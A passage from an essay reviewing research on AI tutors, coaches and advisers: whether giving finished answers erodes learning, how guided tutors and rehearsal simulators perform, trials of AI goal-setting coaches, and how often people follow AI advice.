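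The third experiment suggests that the tool worked mainly by showing people a good example. Some of the 2,003 participants only looked at a letter that the AI had rewritten, and couldn't edit it. They spent about three minutes less than people who practised alone, but wrote better letters afterwards and were still ahead by 0.32 standard deviations a day later. They did as well as people who had practised with the tool, so working on the letter seems to have added little.

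These experiments are a serious problem for the claim that giving people finished answers erodes their ability. They were much larger than Shen and Tamkin's, and two of them tested people a day later, while Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz right after the task.

A study from Berlin casts doubt on the common advice to try on your own before asking an AI for help. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook before a test without AI. Students who could question an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than students who had only the text. Students who had to read for ten minutes before they could use the tutor did not do significantly better than those with only the text.

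The researchers had predicted the opposite. The difference between immediate and delayed access could be due to chance (p = 0.066), so this is only weak evidence that waiting does harm. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long messages as soon as they could, while the others asked questions gradually as they read. The tutor helped most with students who knew little about the subject and were good at managing their own study.

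### Why finished answers sometimes teach

Lira and colleagues argue that learning depends on both effort and how much a person gets out of that effort. A simplified version is:

**skill gained = effort × amount learned per unit of effort**

Suppose someone practising alone puts in 10 units of effort and gains 1 point of skill from each, for a total of 10 (these numbers are invented). If an AI shows her a good example, she might put in half the effort but learn three times as much from each unit, for a total of 15. If she copies the example without reading it, she puts in almost no effort and learns almost nothing, however good the example is.

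How much an example teaches depends partly on the subject. Someone who has just been told that less is more can see which sentences a rewritten cover letter leaves out. But the answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which doesn't show how to reach it. Lira and colleagues aren't sure their result would carry over to maths or programming.

However, people can learn from maths answers that include the steps. In an experiment with 274 people, reported in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with less than 2% for those who had no help. They learned even though the solutions gave them the whole answer.

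Incentives probably mattered too. The Turkish students' practice scores counted towards their grades, and Shen and Tamkin told their developers to finish as fast as they could, so both groups had a good reason to take the answer and move on. In the cover-letter experiments, by contrast, the researchers offered a reward for the later test, where nobody could use AI. A company that measures how quickly its teams finish their project reviews should expect them to take answers from an AI coach and move on, as the Turkish students did with the plain chatbot.

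The results also depend on what the people without AI were doing. When a developer makes a mistake in Trio, the program fails and she has to find out why, but a writer gets no error message for a bad cover letter. A day after the first cover-letter experiment, people who had practised alone did no better than people who hadn't practised at all. The AI tool therefore replaced a few minutes of practice from which people learned almost nothing, whereas developers would have learned quite a lot from the struggles that the coding assistant replaced.

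The team with the late launch is more like the letter writers, since nothing crashes if it blames the wrong cause. A coach that only asks questions could leave the team practising the same mistakes. Before their first review, the coach could show them a good one from another company, including how people there tested their explanations. The team would see what a careful review looks like without getting any answers about its own launch.

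### How far the 2026 tutors withheld answers

Several recent trials tested AI tutors over weeks or years of ordinary teaching. The most encouraging is Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), which covers 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in about half their maths lessons for eight weeks, while the others had their usual lessons. The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

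Gemini guided pupils rather than telling them the answer. Only 2.1% of its messages gave a direct solution, while 76.4% asked a question that helped pupils work towards one. Pupils seldom pressed it for solutions, since they were mainly after answers in just 5% of conversations.

But no class used a version of Gemini that gave answers freely, so the trial can't show that withholding answers caused the gain. Teachers also set the goals, wrote opening prompts, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, any of which may have helped. Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. Some pupils are also missing from the data. The AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register trials in advance, lists 1,637 pupils at the final test and a balanced panel of 1,423, presumably those who took both tests.

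The results from Tennessee are more modest. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 middle schools over two years. In remedial sessions, the pupils used Khan Academy's maths exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which was set to withhold answers and respond with hints, questions and step-by-step prompts. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, and an estimated 0.14 if they took part for the whole second year.

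Gains of this size are typical of Khan Academy without an AI tutor, and pupils made little use of Khanmigo. Many pupils in the comparison classes also practised with other maths software. The trial is therefore a fair test of the whole programme but a poor test of Khanmigo's guidance, because the exercises could have produced all the gain.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, a shorter experiment in the same district, randomly assigned some of its more than 6,000 pupils to get AI help while they practised. Those pupils answered fewer questions, but more accurately. Oreopoulos and Low describe the effect on a test one week later as positive but small and imprecise. As in Turkey, pupils did clearly better with the AI, but little or none of that improvement remained without it.

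### Rehearsing with a simulated partner

A pitch rehearsal builds skill differently from a maths tutor. The founder has to speak for herself in a live conversation, and she can repeat it as often as she likes. Kentz, a teacher who is building a platform for such simulations, summarises several studies of this kind of practice in *Does Practicing on an AI Actually Work?* He tells readers to bear his platform in mind, but one of the studies he describes suggests that practice alone may not help, or may even do harm.

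Researchers at Stanford and Georgia Tech had 94 novice counsellors practise with an AI that played a client. Some only practised, while others also received AI feedback that suggested alternative replies and explained the reasons for them. Those who received feedback got better at centring the conversation on the client, while those who only practised did not improve and became less empathic over time.

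According to a reader's comment under Kentz's post, the researchers' explanation is that the simulated client reacted the same way whether or not the counsellors showed empathy, so the counsellors gradually stopped showing it. If this is right, people learn whatever their simulated partner rewards. A founder who practises with a simulated investor as friendly as the ones in PitchQuest could learn that a vague answer about competitors does no harm, unless the feedback afterwards corrects her.

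A negotiation study also found a benefit from feedback. Researchers at Columbia University built a chatbot called ACE, which bargains with people and then points out their mistakes, using examples written by experts. They had 374 people negotiate twice. People who received ACE's feedback improved more than those who received no feedback or a different kind of feedback.

None of the studies Kentz describes is about pitching. Negotiation is probably the closest topic, because a founder also has to persuade someone whose interests differ from her own. In a study of 60 medical students, those who practised on simulated patients raised their scores on a knowledge test by 17.1 points, compared with 10.7 for students taught with ordinary case studies. But a knowledge test doesn't measure how well students talk to patients, and Kentz doesn't mention any test with real clients or opponents. Someone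 who improves against a chatbot may partly have learned how to handle that chatbot.

In both the counselling and the negotiation study, the useful part was the AI's advice on what people had done wrong and what they could have said, which goes beyond the role of a coach. Questions such as "How do you think your client felt when you said that?" might have worked as well, but Kentz mentions no group that received only such questions. For now, the evidence favours rehearsals that end with specific feedback. The person still gives the real pitch alone, so this advice doesn't take over the decision the way a recommended launch date would.

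### Keeping a skill one already has

In nearly all of these trials, people were learning something new. A manager with twenty years of experience who lets an AI write her reviews might lose her skill slowly, and an experiment that lasts an hour or even a term can't detect that.

Some evidence comes from older technologies. Bastani and colleagues point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use the autopilot less, so that they could still fly safely when it failed. Lira and colleagues cite research in which drivers who relied on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory. This may be partly because people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use navigation, though some of the studies did follow drivers over time.

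The board game Go offers a more hopeful example. According to research that Lira and colleagues cite, human players' moves have become better and more original since AI overtook them, and top players say that the AI's solutions have inspired them. Go programs show players the best move rather than asking them reflective questions. But serious players study these moves between games and then have to play without help, so they keep practising the skill and have a strong reason to understand the moves.

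An experienced manager could similarly run most reviews herself and occasionally compare her account of a delay with one an AI adviser has written from the same records. She would get the AI's ideas without losing the practice. This wouldn't work if her company expected her to use the AI every time because it was faster.

### Teaching people to ask for less help

Designers can teach people to ask for only as much help as they need, instead of making the AI withhold answers. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) built *HelpCoach*, an add-on for chatbots that checks a student's question before the chatbot receives it. A good question names the knowledge the student is missing and the kind of help they want, such as a hint or a worked example. If the question leaves out either one, HelpCoach suggests options based on the student's work so far and prompts them to revise it. Once students write specific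 questions on their own, HelpCoach stops interrupting.

Few students do this naturally. In a study of 44 undergraduates using a chatbot in a web programming course, fewer than a quarter of their questions named both things. A student who writes "I still don't get it" may want one example but receive the complete solution.

The researchers then tested HelpCoach with 40 college students. All of them were first trained to ask specific questions. They then did three programming tasks, half of them with HelpCoach. The students with HelpCoach asked more specific questions even in their first drafts, before it had prompted any changes. A week later, they also remembered more of what they had learned, by 1.1 standard deviations. With only 20 students in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.8, and a first study this small is more likely to overstate an effect than understate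 it.

This design avoids much of the paternalism objection, because a student can still ask for a direct answer but has to say what the question is. The design also doesn't depend on keeping people away from other chatbots, which is hard. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 25% to 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. An employee whose coach refuses to answer can open another chatbot, but if she has learned to ask for a hint, she can do that there too.

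An AI coach for project reviews could step back as people improve. In a team's first review, it would ask all the questions. By the fourth, it could have the team members write their own questions first, then add only the ones they missed. If they still couldn't think of any questions by the tenth review, they would have become good at answering the coach's questions without learning to ask their own.

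## Do coached people get better results, and do they use the coach?

Someone who wants a new job or a profitable business may not care whether an AI coach teaches her anything, as long as it helps her reach that goal. The best evidence on whether AI coaches help comes from randomised trials in which people set their own goals and researchers checked their progress weeks or months later.

### Trials of AI coaching for personal goals

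The best-known early trials predate ChatGPT. *Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reports two ten-month trials with students at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, 105 students each had six hour-long Skype sessions with a professional coach, and another 105 had no coaching. In the second, which began in November 2019, 134 students could talk to Vici, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, and another 134 could not. Vici followed a script, asking how important and feasible a goal was, helping the student settle on actions, and later asking about progress and obstacles.

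Each student chose two goals and regularly rated their progress and how difficult the goals were. The researchers combined the two ratings into one score, which rose from 26 to 41 among students who used Vici and from 27 to 35 in their control group. Among students with human coaches, it rose from 28 to 41, while the control group for that experiment went from 26 to 38. Terblanche and colleagues conclude that Vici was as effective as the human coaches.

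The trials can't quite support that. The researchers compared two trials that started two years apart, rather than randomly assigning students to a chatbot or a human coach, and the second trial overlapped with the pandemic. They also analysed only students who had answered all eight surveys, which left 94 of the 105 with human coaches but 75 of the 134 with Vici. Students who had given up on their goals may well have stopped answering the surveys too. Vici also stayed available for the last three months, after the human coaching had ended.

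*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, March 2026) reports a trial of an AI career coach in which 517 employed adults set three career goals for the coming month. One group only typed in their goals. As a tougher comparison for the coach, a second group first spent at least 20 minutes answering written questions about their background, priorities and the work that energised them. The third group covered much the same ground in conversation with the coach, "Leon", which ran on Claude Sonnet and helped them put their goals into words.

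Two weeks later, people rated their progress on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support. Leon's advantage over no support was 0.33 standard deviations, which means the average coached person reported more progress than about 63% of the people without support. Its advantage over the questionnaire could easily be due to chance.

If a list of questions works about as well as an AI coach, the case for buying the coach is weaker. The list costs almost nothing and may be the safest option, because it carries no risk of confabulation or flattery.

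But 53 people abandoned the questionnaire in the first session, while 31 dropped out of the other two groups combined. The compulsory 20 minutes probably put them off, and those who stayed may have been unusually determined, which would make the questionnaire look more effective than it was. People were also more likely to recommend Leon, and felt more accountable to it for reaching their goals. Schimpf and colleagues think this sense of accountability is the main thing a conversation adds, since people who felt more accountable also reported more progress.

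The analysis covers only 323 of the 517 people, because the rest dropped out or failed an attention check. If Leon did nothing for them, its average benefit across everyone offered it would be closer to 0.2 standard deviations than 0.33.

Better goals don't necessarily lead to more action. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 543 people in which guidance and feedback from a chatbot helped people write better goals and plans, but didn't make them more committed to the goals or more determined to act on them.

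All these trials relied on self-reports. Studies that measure behaviour or health directly have found less favourable results. *Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomised study in which 54 people used an exercise app with or without an AI coach. Those with the coach enjoyed exercise more and believed more strongly in its benefits, but their activity trackers showed no clear advantage. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest advantage.

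The longest recent trial compared AI with human coaching for people at risk of diabetes. According to *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, a review of such programmes, Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) gave 183 people an app with daily personalised messages and referred 185 to a programme with human coaches. After a year, 16.9% of the app group and 20.0% of the human-coached group had lost at least 5% of their weight. Among those whose blood sugar had started in the prediabetes range, 26.9% of each group had lowered it by a set amount. These results are the best evidence that software can match human coaches at something, because they come from measurements rather than opinions. However, the goals of losing weight and exercising were already set, so users had less to decide than the team reviewing its late launch.

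### Goals that people write themselves

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is worth having people write their own goals even if an AI could write better ones. Around New Year, 470 American adults each wrote a reflection on the past year. Half then wrote three goals themselves. The others received three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word.

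The AI's goals averaged 4.7 out of 5 on the usual standards for goals, such as being specific, measurable and tied to a date, compared with 3.7 for the goals people had written. But two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals said they had acted on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those given the AI's. People also remembered their own goals more accurately, although the AI's contained more numbers and deadlines to remember.

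Chi and colleagues attribute the difference in commitment to ownership, the feeling that a goal is one's own. People with AI-written goals felt much less ownership, and this accounted statistically for most of the difference. The loss was about 55% larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities than among those with a lot. The researchers point out that people with little confidence may also be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

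This is probably the strongest result in favour of leaving the content to the person. The AI's goals were good, so errors in them don't explain it. The result also suggests that the team with the late launch is more likely to change the weekly meeting, which was the team's own idea, than to appoint a security lead, which the AI proposed in its takeaway document. But the experiment was an extreme case, because people couldn't edit the AI's goals, reject them or ask for others, which they could do with almost any real adviser.

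### Business owners and founders

Business results are harder to improve than a person's sense of progress. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis et al., 2024) reports a five-month field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received a standard business guide, and others could ask a GPT-4 "mentor" for advice on WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no difference to revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the experiment did about 15% better with it, while those whose businesses were struggling did about 8% worse.

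The researchers first suggested that struggling owners had asked for help with harder problems. They later put more weight on which advice the owners acted on. Struggling owners tended to adopt generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while the others chose ideas that suited their business.

The mentor gave advice, so this was not a test of coaching. It is still relevant because advocates of coaching expect people to filter out bad ideas using what they know about their own situation. The owners all knew their shops and customers better than GPT-4 did, but that wasn't enough for the struggling ones to filter out bad advice. A coach might have helped them by asking, "If you charge 10% less, how many more customers do you need?" It might also have left them with no new ideas. Nobody has tested a coach against the adviser. Today's models would probably give less generic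 advice than GPT-4 did.

*AI That Helps Us Help Each Other* (Huang, Easterday and Gerber, 2025) describes a system much closer to coaching, which prepares a first-time founder and their human mentor for a meeting. A chatbot asks the founder about the customers, the problem and the current plan. It compares the answers with a list of common mistakes, which researchers compiled by observing experienced mentors, and asks about each risk it finds. The founder then decides which risks to put on the agenda.

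The mentor sees a summary, the risks the founder chose or left out, the AI's reasons for raising them, and the whole conversation. The system coaches the founder but advises the mentor, suggesting how to run the meeting. The mentor can rewrite the list of risks without programming.

One founder planned to connect artists with local fairs. The chatbot asked how she would reach the artists and what evidence she had that this would work, and she admitted she hadn't thought about it. Another founder already knew he had no plan for distribution, but had kept working on his app because it made him feel productive. He said he felt "called out", in a good way. The system missed that the first founder disagreed with her co-founder about which idea to pursue, because its list contained nothing about teamwork. The mentor spotted the problem and added it to the list.

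In the field study, one mentor met once with each of 11 founders at a university. The mentor and the founders said these meetings were more focused and got to difficult subjects sooner. But the study had no comparison group, and Huang and colleagues did not measure whether any of the businesses did better. The study shows that such a system can fit into real mentoring, and it gives some idea of where problems arise.

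Several founders were more open with the chatbot than with their mentor because they felt less judged. But the mentor could read everything they wrote, and he drew conclusions from what they left out. When one founder kept the risk that nobody would adopt his product off the agenda, the mentor took it as a sign of overconfidence. Founders who know this may become more guarded in later sessions, but a single meeting is too short to show whether they do.

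### What happens when people ask for advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the largest trial of personal advice from an AI, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed their hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later, so drop-out is much less of a worry than in the coaching trials.

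Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and even 62% of people with the most severe problems had followed it. Giving the AI personal details about the user slightly raised the share who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%.

These figures should be read cautiously, because 59.5% of the people who had only talked about hobbies also said they had followed the AI's advice. A person can follow a suggestion to try a new recipe without giving up much judgment. The trial also can't show whether people would have rejected bad advice, because there was so little of it. A filter blocked potentially harmful messages, but even without it only 22 participants would have received one. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a later experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted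 moral advice that the AI had justified badly.

Following the advice did not make people noticeably happier. Those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse for a while, and at the follow-up their well-being was no higher than that of people who had discussed hobbies. But it is hard for one 20-minute conversation to raise well-being, even when the advice is good. For example, someone may get excellent advice about a pension and feel no different three weeks later.

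The trials don't show that coaching works better than advice, even though Leon's users made progress and these people did not become happier. The trials measured different things, and Luettgau and colleagues had no group whose AI only asked questions. The finding that people readily act on advice is more useful for the argument about risk. If most people follow an AI's personal advice whatever the stakes, the AI's safety depends heavily on how good the advice is.

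### Where AI coaches fall short of human ones

Several of these trials found that software coaches did about as well as human coaches at helping people pursue a goal. Teaching someone to use complex software is harder, because the coach has to notice what the learner is doing wrong. In *DIGITAL COACH*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) recorded 72 sessions in which human experts taught beginners to use programs such as Excel and the 3D design tool Blender. They then had Gemini 3 Flash, a fast Google model, coach ten other beginners through 36 similar sessions.

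| | Human coach | AI coach |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the learner finished the tutorial | 72 of 72 | 9 of 36 |
| Average progress on a test task before coaching | 33% | 13% |
| Average progress on a test task after coaching | 88% | 45% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers did not assign learners at random, and those with the AI started out knowing less. Human coaches could also draw on the learner's screen, but the AI couldn't.

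In the conversations, the AI mostly told learners what to click next, and one learner kept getting the same instruction about a button that did not exist. Human coaches explained more, asked more questions and pointed out mistakes. Learners whose coaches diagnosed more mistakes tended to improve more.

Chen and colleagues also tried to fix this by giving six models a list of coaching methods, with examples, and telling them to choose the most suitable. The models kept giving orders almost as often as before. A page of instructions therefore doesn't always turn an adviser into a coach, although the strongest current models are newer than the ones they tested.

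*AI-enhanced coaching*, by Hill, Malamut and colleagues, describes an informal test in which Hill asked ChatGPT 5.1 for feedback on three maths lessons that experts had already rated. ChatGPT judged the weak lesson well but disagreed most with the experts about the best one. It criticised that lesson's teacher for accepting several correct answers and recommended "concise, step-by-step directions", which would have left pupils with less to think about.

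AI feedback can still help when the facts are already on record. In *From Dashboards to Dialogue* (2025), Costa, Morgan and colleagues had 16 people drive laps in a simulator and review them using video and data, with and without an AI coach that talked them through each lap. With the coach, they drove faster and steered better in the short term, and found the reviews more useful, but were slightly more nervous. The results are encouraging but preliminary, since the study had only 16 drivers and no later test. The coach was also giving feedback on a skill that lap times measure clearly, and a team reviewing a late launch has no comparable measure.

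### How many people want to be coached

No published figures seem to show how often people ask an AI to coach them. The closest figures are rough and more than a year old. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, classified 49% of messages as "asking", which covers guidance, advice and information, and 40% as "doing", where the user wants a finished piece of work such as an email. Most people who sent "asking" messages probably wanted an answer rather than a series of questions. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that the share of Claude conversations in which users handed over a whole task had risen from 27% to 39% in about eight months.

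The investors in the study by Reicherts and colleagues tried both an assistant that recommended funds and one that commented on their reasoning. They were evenly split between the two, and their preference depended on their personality, expertise and way of making decisions. The same paper cites an experiment in which pilots were more willing to accept an AI that supported them throughout a decision than one that recommended an airport. Supporting them throughout also led to less overreliance. Experts may find a recommendation less convenient than it looks, because they still have to check it.

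Many people don't expect an AI coach to question them. Several of the founders in the study by Huang and colleagues thought the system would give them answers, as ChatGPT does. Some typed so little that the system's diagnosis was shallow or raised risks they had already dealt with. One changed his mind after the meeting, when he saw how his answers had helped the mentor.

Education has the most evidence on whether people use a coach, and much of it is discouraging. Pupils in the Tennessee trial by Oreopoulos and Low seldom used Khan Academy's AI tutor, even though it was built into the exercises they were doing. WGU Labs, in *The Impact of an AI-Assisted Learning Tool on Student Outcomes*, reports that only a fraction of the students invited to use an AI learning platform did so. Those who used it liked it, but did no better in their courses. In a study that Hill and colleagues describe,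 many teachers never found time to read the automated feedback on their lessons.

Pilots can hide this by reporting mainly on people who took part. *Does AI deliver?* (Hudson, Rogers and Kunath, 2026) describes how Duke University added conversations with an AI coach to six online courses on Coursera. Learners had to explain ideas to the coach to move through a series of checkpoints. Learners and instructors recommended the tool. But Duke had invited people to try these ungraded conversations (*We Need Learners Like You*, 2025), so those who did were probably keener than average.

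The University of London's *Evidence-led course design* (2026) reports that more learners completed their courses after the university added the same coach to 16 courses. The university had also redesigned how those courses began, so the coach may explain only part of the increase, or none of it.

People can also be more likely to start and finish a programme when software runs it. In the diabetes trial, 93% of people started the AI programme and 64% completed it, compared with 83% and 50% for the human-coached programme. The app was available at any time and sent a message every day, while the human programme began with 16 weekly sessions. People seem to accept guidance when it takes little effort at a time, which is hard to achieve in coaching that requires half an hour of hard thinking.

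### When people leave the coach for a direct answer

A coach can reduce risk only for the people who use it. Suppose a company is choosing between a coach and a carefully tested adviser for its staff. In the earlier invented example, the coach's errors cost $2,000 per 100 decisions and the adviser's cost $10,000. Suppose also that staff who lose patience with the coach ask an ordinary chatbot that has no information about the company. If the chatbot gives bad advice on 30 of every 100 decisions and people follow that advice 60% of the time, it causes 18 wrong choices, which cost $18,000.

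| Share of staff who stay with the coach | Cost of AI errors per 100 decisions |
|---|---|
| 100% | $2,000 |
| 75% | $6,000 |
| 50% | $10,000 |
| 25% | $14,000 |

If everyone would have used the careful adviser, the coach is the safer choice only if it keeps more than half of the staff. In general, the share who must stay is

**(C − A) ÷ (C − K)**

where *K* is the cost of errors with the coach, *A* the cost with the company's own adviser, and *C* the cost with whatever people turn to instead. The worse the alternative, the more people the coach has to keep. If the chatbot's errors cost $34,000, the coach would have to keep three-quarters of them.

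Leaving the coach is sometimes reasonable. A founder with a question about export rules should look up the answer, and someone who leaves after ten minutes may already have formed her own view. People who leave at the first question are more of a concern, and they may be the least confident. In the experiment by Chi and colleagues, the least confident people lost the most ownership of their goals when an AI wrote them.

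A company can find out how many people stop using the coach by counting everyone who was offered it, instead of surveying those who finished. It is harder to learn where they went, because the company has no record of a chatbot someone uses on their own phone. One remedy is to let the coach answer when someone insists. It would then be acting as an adviser, but the company could at least test those answers, and they could draw on what the person had already told the coach.
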